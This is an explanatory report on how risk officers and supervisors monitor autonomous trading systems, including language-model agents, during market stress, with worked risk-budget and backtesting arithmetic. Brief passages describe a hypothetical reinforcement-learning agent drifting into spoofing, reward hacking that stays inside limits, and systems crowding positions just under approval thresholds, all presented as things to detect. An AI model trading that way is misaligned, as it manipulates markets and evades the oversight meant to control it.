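# Monitoring the behaviour of autonomous trading systems under market stress

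## What an autonomous trading system is and what can be observed of it

An autonomous trading system is software that decides on and places trades without a person approving each one. Examples include a fixed rule that buys when a short-run average price rises above a long-run average, a statistical model that its owners refit every quarter, and an agent that uses a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) to read the news and send orders. Banks, hedge funds and specialist trading firms have traded by algorithm for decades, and ordinary brokerage customers have begun to use language-model agents.

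A risk officer within the firm watches how much risk an autonomous trading system takes, while a supervisor, meaning a public authority, oversees the firm or the market. Their work is hardest under market stress, when many prices fall together, buyers become scarce, and forecasts that suited calmer months lose their accuracy. They usually cannot tell why the software made a particular choice, but its orders, positions and losses are recorded, so monitoring starts from those records.

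In this report, a trading system is autonomous if it places orders without a person approving each one. A person may still set its limits, watch it all day and be able to switch it off. Some writers reserve the word for software that runs with no supervision at all, which accounts for a good part of the disagreement about how common autonomy is.

### One decision, from data to fill

Suppose a central bank publishes a statement at ten in the morning. A system takes in the text together with the latest prices and forecasts that a share in an index fund will gain 0.3% by the next day. A sizing rule turns the forecast into a target and raises the holding from €10 million to €12 million. Another component splits the €2 million purchase into twenty orders of €100,000, each with a price limit of €50.05 a share. Twenty minutes later, the system has completed eighteen of the orders at an average price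 of €50.02, compared with €50.00 at the time of the forecast. Each completed trade is a fill, and the two-cent difference is slippage, which comes to 0.04% of €1.8 million, or about €720. The system's policy is the decision rule that leads from the observations to the position.

The risk officer can keep a record at every step. People outside the firm see little before the order.

| Step | In the example | What the risk officer can record | What a trading venue or supervisor can record |
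| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Statement, latest prices | Every input and its time of arrival | Nothing of what the system used |
| Forecast | +0.3% by tomorrow | The forecast and, a day later, its error | Nothing |
| Position size | €10m to €12m | The target and the limits in force | Positions, where firms must report them |
| Order | 20 × €100,000, at most €50.05 | Every order, change and cancellation | The same, for orders that reach the venue |
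| Fill | 18 orders at €50.02 | Price, delay, slippage | Price, size, time |

Even the risk officer may have no forecast to examine, because some systems turn prices directly into orders without producing one.

Real systems have more parts. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body in which market participants develop standards for wholesale trading, gives an illustrative example in *AI in Trading* (2026). A firm quotes buying and selling prices for currencies. Language models turn news, central bank data and analysts' reports into signals, but they are slow, so the firm keeps them several steps away from the market. Other models forecast prices and client interest, compare positions with the firm's appetite for risk, and estimate what a trade will cost. Execution algorithms then choose how, where and when to trade. Finally, gateway controls, which are automatic checks outside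 the AI, hold every trade to limits on position, size and price. The gateway also gives observers a useful record of the orders it refused, so they can see refusals rising before any limit is breached.

How much of this chain anyone can see depends on its builders. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides a financial agent into four layers: data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control. It treats both the agent's autonomy and the visibility of its behaviour to supervisors as design parameters.

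### What can change after approval

Gong orders the history of financial automation by how much of the work the software covers, from rules to predictions to whole workflows. Monitoring requires ordering systems instead by which parts can still change after a firm has tested them, approved them and let them trade.

A fixed algorithm changes only when a person edits its code, but its behaviour still varies with market conditions. For example, a rule that sells whenever price volatility doubles may make no trades for years and then trade heavily for a week.

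A periodically retrained model keeps its structure while its owners refit its parameters to newer data. If they retrain it on set dates, they can test each version before it trades. In FMSB's currency example, the models update from live data, which leaves less opportunity for such testing, and FMSB asks for real-time controls in proportion to the risk.

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score such as profit, and shifts towards the actions that score well. A firm can train a system this way in simulation and then freeze it, after which it can be monitored as a fixed algorithm. In online reinforcement learning, training continues while the system trades real money, so its policy may no longer be the one the firm approved. FMSB imagines two firms that each deploy such agents to quote prices in corporate bonds, with little human input. An agent might treat a price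 movement caused by its own orders as a new signal and trade more aggressively. Similar agents at both firms might withdraw from the market at the same moment. Training for better execution might even lead an agent to place large orders and cancel them quickly to improve its fills, a form of market manipulation called spoofing, without anyone having designed it to do so. FMSB concedes that this level of autonomy would make it hard to say how a firm should test the system.

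Language-model agents have the most parts that can change. The owner can alter the written instructions, the tools and the data sources, and the vendor can update the underlying model. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026), by three co-founders of the firm Altbridge, describes a system of 44 agents that divides money among 18 asset classes. A "meta agent" compares past forecasts with actual returns over a rolling three-year window, looks for weaknesses, and rewrites the other agents' instructions and code. It is kept away from the files that hold the investment mandate. A person must approve changes above a set threshold of importance; smaller ones take effect without approval, though the system logs them all. The system produces a memo for an investment committee and does not trade autonomously, but an autonomous version could use the same machinery.

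### Return, risk and the example fund

Return is the percentage change in an investment's value over a period. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how widely they vary around their average, and is usually stated per year. If a strategy has 10% annual volatility and its returns follow the bell curve, its annual return will be within ten percentage points of the average in about two years out of three. Extreme market returns are more common than the bell curve implies, so volatility is a poor guide to how bad the worst year could be.

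Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of returns move together. At 1 they move in exact proportion, at 0 they have no linear relation, and at −1 one rises in proportion as the other falls. Covariance combines the correlation with the size of the movements:

covariance of A and B = correlation × volatility of A × volatility of B

Leverage is the total size of a fund's positions, with bets on falling prices counted as positive amounts, divided by its capital. A fund with €100 million of capital and €150 million of positions has leverage of 1.5. Drawdown is the fall from the highest value so far:

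drawdown = 1 − current value ÷ highest value so far

A fund that grows from €100 million to €110 million and then drops to €99 million is in a drawdown of 10%, although it has lost only 1% since the start.

The example fund, which serves for later calculations, holds four strategies with equal capital. Each has 10% annual volatility, each pair has a correlation of 0.2, and the fund's own volatility must stay below 9%. To find that volatility, write w for a strategy's share of the capital and add up over every pair of strategies, including each strategy paired with itself:

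fund variance = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ covarianceᵢⱼ

Four of the sum's sixteen terms pair a strategy with itself and contribute 0.25² × 0.10² = 0.000625 each. The other twelve pair two different strategies and contribute 0.25² × 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.000125 each. The total is 0.0025 + 0.0015 = 0.0040. The fund's annual volatility is the square root of this total, 6.3%, or about 0.4% on an ordinary trading day.

None of the four strategies would meet the 9% volatility limit alone, but the fund does because they partly offset one another. If their correlations were zero, the fund's volatility would be 5%. With the fund's volatility at 6.3%, the system could multiply every position by 1.42 before reaching the limit, so a fund that began with positions equal to its capital would end with leverage of 1.42. These figures depend on volatilities and correlations estimated from past returns.

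### How far autonomy had gone by late 2026

FMSB found in February 2026 that AI in wholesale markets works inside larger automated systems, most often in small modules that forecast prices or estimate how easily an asset will trade, and that human traders can intervene. As far as FMSB knew, no firm used generative AI to trade directly or ran a fully autonomous system. FMSB also writes that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions, which is consistent with these findings because people can supervise a system without approving each order. FMSB drew on discussions with its members and gives no counts.

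*AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), from the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), reports on a questionnaire that 323 institutions answered in the first half of 2025. It found that 53% used AI or planned to within a year. The share was 72% among the 36 proprietary traders, which trade with their own money. Well over half of those adopters used AI to tune trading algorithms or to predict prices. Thirteen institutions used reinforcement learning. About 78% had no plan to introduce AI agents in the following twelve months, and 89% had no formal document governing their use.

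The European Securities and Markets Authority surveyed 728 firms a few months later. Its *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) lists 836 uses of AI, of which ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. Respondents classed 5% of all uses as running with the human "out of the loop". The survey probably missed much of the specialist trading industry, since 319 responses came from Portugal and Malta and eight from the Netherlands. Both surveys are about AI, so a fixed algorithm that trades all day without approval may not appear in either.

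Later evidence from professionals is consistent with this. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* reports that 55% of the 131 managers polled by the consultancy Mercer in February and March 2026 had AI in at least one investment process, mostly to automate work or to assist staff. In November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Traders have a stake in that question, but Gong, who does not, also expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents as supervised assistants and constrained execution modules.

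In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood (2026) let customers connect AI agents to a dedicated account, and warned them that an agent may place orders without their direct input on each one. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that in late September the broker introduced ready-made agents, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, for all of its roughly 29 million customers. Customers can let an agent trade overnight and can choose whether to confirm each trade first. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That is about 200 per account, so the figure may include more than completed trades.

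Unattended agents also trade on prediction markets, where people bet on events. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* reports that one analytics firm attributes more than 30% of the wallets on Polymarket, a crypto-based prediction market, to AI agents. The commentary is by a hydrologist who had never traded and whose own system now runs round the clock without supervision. In April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that finance had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. The hydrologist objects that the committee was looking at regulated firms.

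That objection is partly right, and the surveys are also weakened by their timing, since AFM and ESMA did their fieldwork about a year before Robinhood's launch. Still, the accounts mostly describe different populations. Professional firms ran a great deal of supervised automation, while unattended language-model agents traded mainly for individuals, with sums that none of these surveys measured. The agents' results also gave professionals little reason to adopt them. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* covers a set of contests in which eight leading models traded American technology stocks with $10,000 each, and only six of the 32 results were profitable.

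### Why monitor behaviour, and where that fails

FMSB argues that firms should spend less effort on explaining a model's inner workings and more on monitoring its outputs, with controls that are separate from the model. A reviewer can see how much each input to a five-input regression added to a forecast. But a complex model with a loosely defined objective may leave no intermediate results to inspect, and then nobody can trace an order back to particular inputs. Whichever model is used, the reviewer can check yesterday's forecast against what happened. This is practitioners' reasoning, not a finding. FMSB reports no trial in which output monitoring caught failures that explanation missed, and its members would bear the cost of any requirement to explain their models.

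Even when language-model agents write out their reasons, reading them is not enough to know what the system does. In a March 2026 run of a system built by Ang and colleagues, 21 agents each proposed a method of building the portfolio, reviewed one another's proposals and voted. Maximum diversification won, but the agent that combined the proposals gave it a weight of 3.1% and gave the largest weight, 11.1%, to a method that had come nineteenth. Ang and colleagues say this was intended, because the vote screens the proposals and the combining step favours methods close to the average of all of them. Still, someone who read only the debate would have had the wrong idea of the portfolio.

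Approval covers the system only as it stood on one date. That is enough for a fixed algorithm, but an online learner, or an agent whose vendor updates the model, may no longer be the system that was approved. FMSB wants validators to establish, at a minimum, that the same conditions reproduce the same outputs. According to Ang and colleagues, language models do not fully meet this requirement, because rounding, the grouping of requests and the hardware can alter an answer even at settings meant to remove randomness. The approval test therefore has to record a range of behaviour, which is the baseline against which the risk officer compares the system's live behaviour.

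An observer without access to the models can tell systems apart by measures as crude as the number of trades. In one of the contests that Bloomberg covered, Qwen placed 1,418 trades and Grok 4.20 placed 158 under the same instructions, a ninefold difference.

Behaviour can look normal right up to the event that matters. A strategy that sells insurance against market crashes might gain 1% in most months and have a 1% chance each month of losing 30%. The chance that three years of monitoring show no loss is 0.99³⁶, or about 70%, and in that case the strategy's volatility and drawdown look excellent. Thirty-six months without a loss cannot exclude, at 95% confidence, a monthly chance of disaster of nearly 8%. A risk officer who records positions as well as returns would see the insurance contracts, but positions do not reveal a flaw in how a system will respond to a crash. FMSB's bond agent,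 which chases its own price movements, has such a flaw. Its orders barely move the price in a busy market, so the fault stays hidden until trading thins out.

Live monitoring needs to be supplemented with tests and replays. In a test, the risk officer gives the system market conditions it has not encountered in live trading and records the trades it proposes. In a replay, the risk officer gives the same version of the software the stored inputs of a past decision and checks whether the behaviour recurs. Both are harder with language models. These models were trained on texts about past crashes, so a test set in March 2020 measures the model's memory as well as its judgement. Ang and colleagues disguise names and dates in the inputs but do not claim that this solves the problem. Invented crises avoid the problem, but they may not resemble the next real one. Replay becomes impossible once a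 vendor retires the model, which is why Ang and colleagues recommend archiving the exact prompts, outputs and model identifiers behind each decision.

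## Whether the system keeps to its risk budget

The risk officer can use a record of positions and estimates of volatility and correlation to work out each day how much risk the system is running and how much each strategy contributes. The firm's risk budget caps the total and gives each strategy a share. The example fund has a 9% ceiling. Suppose the firm also wants each of the fund's four strategies to contribute a quarter of the risk.

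### How much each strategy contributes

A strategy's share of capital is a poor guide to its share of risk. In a typical portfolio of 60% American stocks and 40% bonds, the stocks often account for more than 90% of the volatility. Adding up the strategies' separate volatilities does not work either. In the example fund, they add up to 10% (four lots of 25% × 10%), but the fund's volatility is 6.3%.

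The standard method starts from the change in the fund's volatility, σ, when strategy i receives slightly more capital. Differentiating the double sum for fund variance gives

change in σ per unit of capital = Σⱼ wⱼ covarianceᵢⱼ ÷ σ

The sum on the right is the covariance of strategy i with the whole fund. Multiplying by the capital that the strategy already has gives its risk contribution:

risk contributionᵢ = wᵢ × covariance(i, fund) ÷ σ

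These contributions add up to the fund's volatility. The sum of wᵢ × covariance(i, fund) over all strategies is the fund's covariance with itself, σ², and dividing by σ gives σ. Maillard, Roncalli and Teiletche (2008), in *On the properties of equally-weighted risk contributions portfolios*, derive this result from Euler's theorem. The result holds for any risk measure that doubles when every position doubles, as *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007) explains, so the risk officer can also divide the measures of large losses described below among the strategies.

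If the fourth strategy's volatility doubles to 20% while the capital and correlations stay the same, its covariance with the fund is 0.25 × 0.20² + 3 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.013, and the fund's volatility rises to 8.14%. The strategy then contributes 0.25 × 0.013 ÷ 0.0814, or 3.99 percentage points, of the fund's volatility.

| | Share of capital | Contribution before | Contribution after | Share of risk after |
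| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategies 1 to 3, each | 25% | 1.58 points | 1.38 points | 17% |
| Strategy 4 | 25% | 1.58 points | 3.99 points | 49% |
| Fund | 100% | 6.32% | 8.14% | 100% |

One strategy now supplies about half the fund's risk, much more than the firm intended. A risk officer who watched only the 9% limit would miss this. Halving that strategy's capital and holding the difference in cash would restore both the equal shares of risk and the 6.3%.

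The riskiest strategy does not always contribute the most to the fund's risk. In one example from Maillard and colleagues, four assets with volatilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% receive equal capital. The 30% asset contributes 14% of the risk and the 20% asset contributes 26%, because the 30% asset partly offsets the most volatile asset, while the 20% asset moves closely with another holding. A good hedge can even have a negative contribution, in which case cutting it would raise the fund's risk.

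Cetingoz and Guéant (2023), in *Asset and Factor Risk Budgeting*, define a portfolio as meeting its risk budget when every contribution to risk equals its prescribed share of the total. If the portfolio has no short positions, exactly one set of weights meets the budget. With short positions, several sets can, so two quite different portfolios may satisfy the same budget and the risk officer still has to look at the positions.

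Their main worry is that dividing a budget by asset can hide an influence that many holdings share, such as interest rates. The example fund has this problem even in its calm state. If a single common factor causes all of the 0.2 correlation, it explains only 20% of each strategy's variance. But the strategies' separate fluctuations largely cancel out in the fund, while the common one doesn't. The factor therefore accounts for half of the fund's variance (0.0020 of 0.0040), even though the fund's report shows four equal contributions to risk.

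Some systems calculate these risk figures themselves. *Risk Budgeting Allocation for Dynamic Risk Measures* (Pesenti, Jaimungal and colleagues, 2023) trains neural networks to choose positions so that each asset contributes a set percentage of the remaining risk at every trading date. The 44-agent system of Ang and colleagues includes a "Chief Risk Officer" agent that reports volatility, drawdown and other measures for each proposed portfolio. The human risk officer should still calculate the figures separately from the firm's own position records, because an error in the system's estimates would distort its positions and its risk report in the same way.

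### Two measures of large losses

Volatility averages over good and bad days alike. Value at risk picks out a bad day. At the 99% level it is the smallest amount x for which the chance of losing x or less is at least 99%. Expected shortfall averages the value at risk over all higher levels, which for smoothly distributed losses is the average loss on the days that exceed it. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, write the two measures for a loss L as

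VaR_α = min {x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ α}

ES_α = 1 ÷ (1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u du, for u from α to 1

Suppose the example fund has €100 million of capital and its returns follow the bell curve. Its daily volatility is 0.4%, and its one-day 99% value at risk is 2.33 times that, or about €0.93 million. The fund should lose more than this on two or three trading days a year. The expected shortfall at the same level is about €1.06 million. Since the bell curve understates extreme losses, both figures are probably too low, especially the expected shortfall.

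Oestmann and Dickhaus explain why expected shortfall is, in theory, a better measure than value at risk. The expected shortfall of two combined positions is never higher than the sum of their separate figures, but their value at risk can be. For example, suppose two independent bets each have a 0.8% chance of losing €10 million next month and no other possible loss. The 99% value at risk of each is zero, because the chance of no loss is 99.2%. The chance that at least one fails is 1.6%, so their combined value at risk is €10 million. Expected shortfall is €8 million for each bet and €10.1 million for the pair, which is less than the €16 million sum and so reflects the benefit of spreading the risk.

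This matters more when software chooses the positions. If training rewards profit and the only constraint is a limit on 99% value at risk, the system will favour bets that lose heavily a little less than 1% of the time. The risk officer can watch for this by dividing expected shortfall by value at risk. At 99%, the ratio is about 1.15 for normally distributed losses, and a rising ratio means that losses beyond the value-at-risk threshold are growing relative to it. But an estimate from a few calm years will leave out the rare loss, as it would for the seller of crash insurance.

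### Checking the loss forecasts

A 99% value-at-risk forecast implies a loss above it, called an exception, on 1% of days. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, gave the standard test of the count. For x exceptions in n days, it compares the likelihood of the record at a true rate of 1% with its likelihood at the observed rate:

statistic = −2 ln [ 0.99ⁿ⁻ˣ × 0.01ˣ ÷ ((1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ × (x/n)ˣ) ]

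Eight exceptions in 250 days, when 2.5 were expected, give a test statistic of about 7.7. Adequate forecasts produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so the risk officer would reject these forecasts.

With only a year of data, the test has little power. It rejects a system with seven exceptions but not one with six, and a system whose losses exceed the forecast on 2% of days, twice the target rate, would pass in about three years out of four. The test also rejects a system with no exceptions in a year, which is a sign of excessive caution, though few risk officers would treat this as urgent.

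The test also doesn't account for when the exceptions happened. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) treats the number of exceptions and their independence as separate properties. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test of independence compares the chance of an exception on the day after an exception with the chance on the day after a normal one. If all eight exceptions fall on isolated days, its statistic is about 0.5, well below the same critical value of 3.84. If they fall in two runs of four, it is about 39. The runs are more dangerous because four large losses in a row can exhaust a fund's cash before anyone revises the forecast. However, the test uses only the previous day, so it would not detect a pattern of exceptions on every second day.

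Both tests are valid only if the risk officer fixes the period in advance. Someone who recalculates the Kupiec statistic every evening and acts the first time it passes 3.84 will raise false alarms far more often than one time in twenty. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022) developed a method for daily checking, aimed mainly at expected shortfall, in *E-backtesting*. They point out that a trading firm's positions change too often for its losses to satisfy the assumptions of most earlier tests.

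The method works like a series of bets that the forecasts are too low. The running total starts at 1. Each day the risk officer calculates an e-value from the loss and the forecasts at level p, then updates the total:

e-value = (loss − VaR, or zero if negative) ÷ [(1 − p) × (ES − VaR)]

new total = old total × (1 − λ + λ × e-value)

The denominator is the average excess loss that the forecasts imply, counting days without an excess loss as zero, so the e-value averages at most 1 when the value at risk is right and the expected shortfall is high enough. The risk officer sets the stake λ between 0 and 1, using only past data. If the forecasts are adequate, the chance that the total ever reaches 10 is then at most one in ten, however often anyone checks it.

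For the example fund at the 97.5% level, value at risk is €0.78 million and expected shortfall is €0.93 million. A loss of €1.08 million gives an e-value of 0.30 ÷ (0.025 × 0.15) = 80. With a stake of 0.01, that loss multiplies the total by 0.99 + 0.80 = 1.79. Four such days in a row raise the total from 1 to just over 10. A day with no loss above value at risk multiplies the total by 0.99.

In *ERCIM News* (2026), Ruodu Wang, one of the method's inventors, described a trial on the NASDAQ Composite share index from 2005 to 2021, with warning lines at 2, 5 and 10. Forecasts that assumed bell-curve shocks failed decisively within months of the 2007–2008 crisis. Models that allowed more extreme shocks lasted longer but also failed. A forecast set 10% above the best of those models did not fail. Because the trial used an index with no trader behind it, it gives little evidence of how fast the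 method would catch a system that changes its own positions.

*E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) shows that an error in the method's value-at-risk forecast can push the average e-value above 1 even when the expected shortfall is correct, which undermines the false-alarm guarantee. Counting how many losses exceed expected shortfall avoids the problem but misses cases where losses get larger without becoming more frequent. The paper's alternative keeps the lowest running total over all plausible values at risk. It needs a stable statistical model of how losses vary over time, which may not exist for a system that keeps changing its positions.

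A long cautious spell also makes the alarm less sensitive. After 250 days with no loss above value at risk, a constant stake of 0.01 leaves the total at 0.08, and the four losses described above would raise it only to 0.83. A stake that adapts to recent data reduces this effect. Restarting the total each quarter is simpler, but each restart allows a further false-alarm probability of up to one in ten.

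### Breaches by the market and by the system

A breach of the risk limit is passive when market moves push risk above the limit while the system's positions stay the same, and active when the system's own trades cause it. What the risk officer investigates depends on the type of breach, since a passive breach may be bad luck but an active one means that a control failed.

A fall in prices can cause a passive breach of a leverage limit. Suppose the example fund holds €142 million of positions on €100 million of capital, with a leverage limit of 1.45. If every position falls by 10%, the positions are worth €127.8 million and the capital is €85.8 million. Leverage has then risen from 1.42 to 1.49, above the limit, although the system has placed no orders.

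Both causes are often present. Suppose the unleveraged fund again starts at 6.3%. The fourth strategy's volatility doubles, and the system then enlarges every position by 15%, which takes the fund to 9.4%. Either change alone would have left it below 9%. To separate the two effects, the risk officer can apply the new market estimates to the old positions, which adds 1.8 points, and then apply the new positions, which adds 1.2. In the opposite order, the market accounts for 2.1 points and the system for 0.9. The firm should choose one order in advance. Applying the market change first is better here because it matches the order of events and shows that the system added risk when the fund had already moved most of the way to its limit.

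A gateway that recalculates the fund's risk before each order can stop an active breach but not a passive one. A badly designed gateway may make a passive breach worse by refusing the sales that would reduce risk.

The arithmetic can also suggest the wrong cause for a breach. A breach by FMSB's bond agent, which chases price movements it caused itself, would look passive because the limit calculation holds positions fixed while prices and volatility change. Recording the system's share of each day's trading volume helps to catch this. If the system made 2% of the trades in a bond, it probably didn't move the price much, but if it made 40%, it may have caused most of the movement.

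### Signs that appear before a breach

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) argues that limits are necessary but can't detect reward hacking, in which software raises its score in a way its designers did not intend, because this can happen without crossing any limit. The paper doesn't test this claim, but it follows from what a limit is, and the bets that lose 0.8% of the time are an example. The risk officer therefore also needs to compare the system's behaviour inside its limits with its baseline.

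A cluster of positions just under a limit is a warning sign. The risk officer can divide risk used by risk allowed each day and track the share of days above 95%. If that share was 5% in the approval tests and is now 40%, either the market has changed or the policy has come to treat the limit as a target. Many small positions, each just below the size that requires a person's approval, are also suspicious.

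The measure is the average change in risk on days after a loss minus the average change on days after a gain, with volatilities and correlations held fixed so that only the system's trades count. A higher value is worse, because it means the system adds more risk after losses than after gains. For example, a policy that doubles its stake after each loss on even bets usually wins back everything, but about one in 32 runs of five bets consists entirely of losses and loses 31 times the first stake. Buying what has just fallen is also a respectable strategy, and a system that did so at approval should continue to, so the system's behaviour needs explaining when it changes from the baseline.

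After a breach, the risk officer can measure how long the system takes to get back within its limit and how much of the excess it removes each day. A slow reduction can be reasonable when there are few buyers, because selling quickly would cost more. The officer can check whether this was the reason by comparing the system's sales with the volume the market could have absorbed. If the system sold almost nothing while others traded normally, a lack of buyers does not explain the delay.

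### When the risk estimate is out of date

Every measure so far uses volatilities estimated from past data. Suppose the example fund's true daily volatility triples overnight, from 0.4% to 1.2%, and stays there. Ten trading days later, an estimate that weights the past 250 days equally will typically have risen to only 0.46%. One that gives the latest day a 6% weight and lets older days fade will have risen to about 0.87%. On the first day of the stress, the probability of a loss larger than the old 99% value at risk is about 22% instead of 1%, and it remains above 1% until the estimate catches up, so exceptions cluster.

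The fast risk estimate is better in a sudden stress, but it also reacts to harmless noise and makes the system trade more. Recording both estimates is sensible, as is treating a wide gap between them as a warning. The slow estimate causes another problem when the stressed days drop out of its one-year window. Measured risk then falls abruptly although nothing has happened in the market, and a system that uses it to size positions will enlarge them. Correlation estimates lag in the same way, and correlations usually rise along with volatilities in a stress.

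A loss forecast made from the fund's own past returns also assumes that the trading policy hasn't changed, because those returns describe what an earlier policy held. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that value at risk bounds the losses of a system with fixed decision logic, and that when the logic changes, the mismatch is structural and better estimates can't fix it. This is too strong for forecasts that apply past market movements to today's positions. Those forecasts are recalculated whenever the positions change, and e-backtesting can compare each day's forecast with that day's loss regardless of which policy chose the positions.

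The system can also exceed its risk budget by trading between one calculation and the next. If it enlarges every position by half just after the overnight forecast, the chance of a loss greater than the forecast 99% value at risk rises from 1% to about 6%. The risk officer should therefore recalculate during the day and record both the actual loss and the loss that the overnight positions would have produced. If only the actual loss exceeds the forecast, the system's trading caused the excess.

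### Volatility targets and forced sales

Many systems correct their own risk by volatility targeting, one of the 21 portfolio methods in the system of Ang and colleagues. The rule is

positions = capital × target volatility ÷ estimated volatility

With a 9% target, €100 million of capital and estimated volatility of 6.3%, the fund holds €142 million. When the fourth strategy's volatility doubles and the estimate reaches 8.1%, the rule allows only €111 million. The system must then sell about €32 million of positions, even if its return forecasts have not changed.

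Volatility tends to rise when prices fall, so these sales usually happen in a falling market. They can push prices down further, which raises the next volatility estimate and triggers more sales. A fund that sells at the bottom and buys back only after volatility falls also locks in its loss.

There is still a good case for the rule. Volatility persists, so a turbulent week is more likely after a turbulent week than after a calm one. If the fund kept its €142 million, its volatility would be 11.6%, well above what the firm agreed to bear. Losses also raise leverage, so a fund that waits may have to sell later anyway, when a lender demands its money back on a date the lender chooses. Selling early by a known rule seems preferable, at least for a fund small enough not to move the market.

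Some of the damage comes from settings that the firm can change. If the target equals the limit, every rise in volatility causes a passive breach, whereas a target of 7.5% under a 9% limit leaves room for volatility to rise by one fifth. A cap of €8 million a day would spread the €32 million sale over four days, though the fund's volatility would still be 10.9% after the first. The risk officer can also work out the sales in advance. If estimated volatility rises by 25%, 50% or 100%, a fund with €142 million of positions has to sell about €28 million, €47 million or €71 million. The risk officer should compare those amounts with the volume that the same markets traded on their worst recent days.

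## How diversification shrinks when correlations rise together

A fund can exceed its risk limit when the system has placed no trades and no strategy has become more volatile. It is enough that the strategies stop offsetting one another. For the example fund, the double sum for fund variance reduces to

fund variance = 0.0025 + 0.0075 × correlation

As the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the fund's volatility rises from 6.3% to 7.9%. It crosses the 9% limit at a correlation of about 0.75 and reaches 9.2% at 0.8. If a system had relied on the correlation in calm markets to hold €142 million of positions on €100 million of capital, its volatility at a correlation of 0.8 would be 13.1%, and a volatility-targeting rule would make it sell about €44 million.

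Each of the four strategies still contributes exactly a quarter of the risk, because the correlations between them have all risen equally. The risk officer would therefore not find the cause in the risk contributions.

Correlation compression is the narrowing of correlations towards one in stress, so that holdings which used to offset each other move together. Traders more often say that correlations converge to one, or speak of a "correlation breakdown". Loretan and English, in *Evaluating "correlation breakdowns" during periods of market volatility*, use the latter term more broadly, for correlations in volatile periods that differ substantially, in either direction, from those in quiet ones. *Correlation breakdowns, spread positions and central counterparty margin models*, a paper on clearing-house margins, covers spread positions, in which a trader buys one contract and sells a related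 one. If each contract has 20% volatility and their correlation is 0.95, the spread has a volatility of 6.3%. If the correlation falls to 0.8, the spread's volatility doubles to 12.6%.

When a system is long one asset and short another, a rising correlation between the two would make the combined position safer. The average correlation between assets can therefore rise while the fund's risk falls. Correlations between the returns of whole strategies avoid this problem, because each return already reflects whether the strategy was long or short.

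### Measuring diversification

The simplest measure is the average of the correlations over all pairs, of which the example fund has six. It gives a tiny position the same weight as a large one. The risk officer can correct this by solving the variance formula for the correlation:

implied average correlation = (σ² − Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²) ÷ ((Σ wᵢσᵢ)² − Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²)

Here σ is the fund's volatility, wᵢ is strategy i's share of capital, and σᵢ is that strategy's volatility. For the example fund, the formula gives (0.0040 − 0.0025) ÷ (0.0100 − 0.0025) = 0.2 without requiring a correlation matrix.

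The average correlation can stay the same while a fund becomes more dependent on one strategy. Suppose the correlations among three of the four strategies rise to 0.8, while the fourth strategy's correlation with each of them falls to −0.4. The average is still 0.2 and the fund's volatility is still 6.3%, but the three strategies now behave almost like one, and the fund depends on the fourth as a hedge. If the system closed the fourth strategy and kept the cash, volatility would rise to 7.0%. Before the change, the same decision would have lowered it to 5.1%.

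Principal component analysis detects this. It replaces the strategies with the same number of uncorrelated combinations, called components, and picks the first to have as much variance as possible. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are the variances of these components, and they add up to the number of strategies, n. If all correlations are equal and positive,

largest eigenvalue = 1 + (n − 1) × correlation

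In the example fund, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix rises from 1.6 to 3.4 out of a total of 4 (40% to 85%) as the correlation goes from 0.2 to 0.8. In the case with the hedge, where the average correlation did not change, it rises from 40% to 71% of the total.

Mark Kritzman and colleagues built the absorption ratio on the same idea, and Portfolio Optimizer's *The Absorption Ratio* sets it out:

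absorption ratio = variance of the k largest components ÷ total variance of all assets

Kritzman and colleagues set k at about a fifth of the number of assets. For four strategies that means one component, and the ratio again goes from 40% to 85%. But the usual version uses covariances, so it also responds to volatility. If the fourth strategy's volatility doubles to 20% while the correlations stay the same, the ratio rises from 40% to 60%.

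The diversification ratio compares the strategies' average volatility with the fund's:

diversification ratio = Σ wᵢσᵢ ÷ σ

The diversification ratio falls from 1.58 to 1.08 in the example fund. For n independent strategies of equal size and volatility, the ratio would be √n, so its square can serve as a count of independent sources of risk. That count falls from 2.5 to 1.2. Choueifaty, Froidure and Reynier, in *Properties of the most diversified portfolio*, work out the mathematics of the ratio and of the portfolio that maximises it. Portfolio Optimizer's *The Diversification Ratio* warns that such a portfolio can still be concentrated by other definitions. If a system's policy maximises the ratio, as one of Ang and colleagues' methods does, the risk officer needs a different measure to check the system.

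These figures are less independent than they look. In the example fund, 40% is 1 ÷ 2.5, and 85% is 1 ÷ 1.18. When the average correlation, the absorption ratio and the diversification ratio all reach warning levels, a risk officer may have only one piece of evidence.

Attilio Meucci wanted a count that depends on the positions held. Meucci, in *Managing diversification*, turns the holdings into uncorrelated bets, finds each bet's share p of the fund's variance, and calculates

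effective number of bets = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

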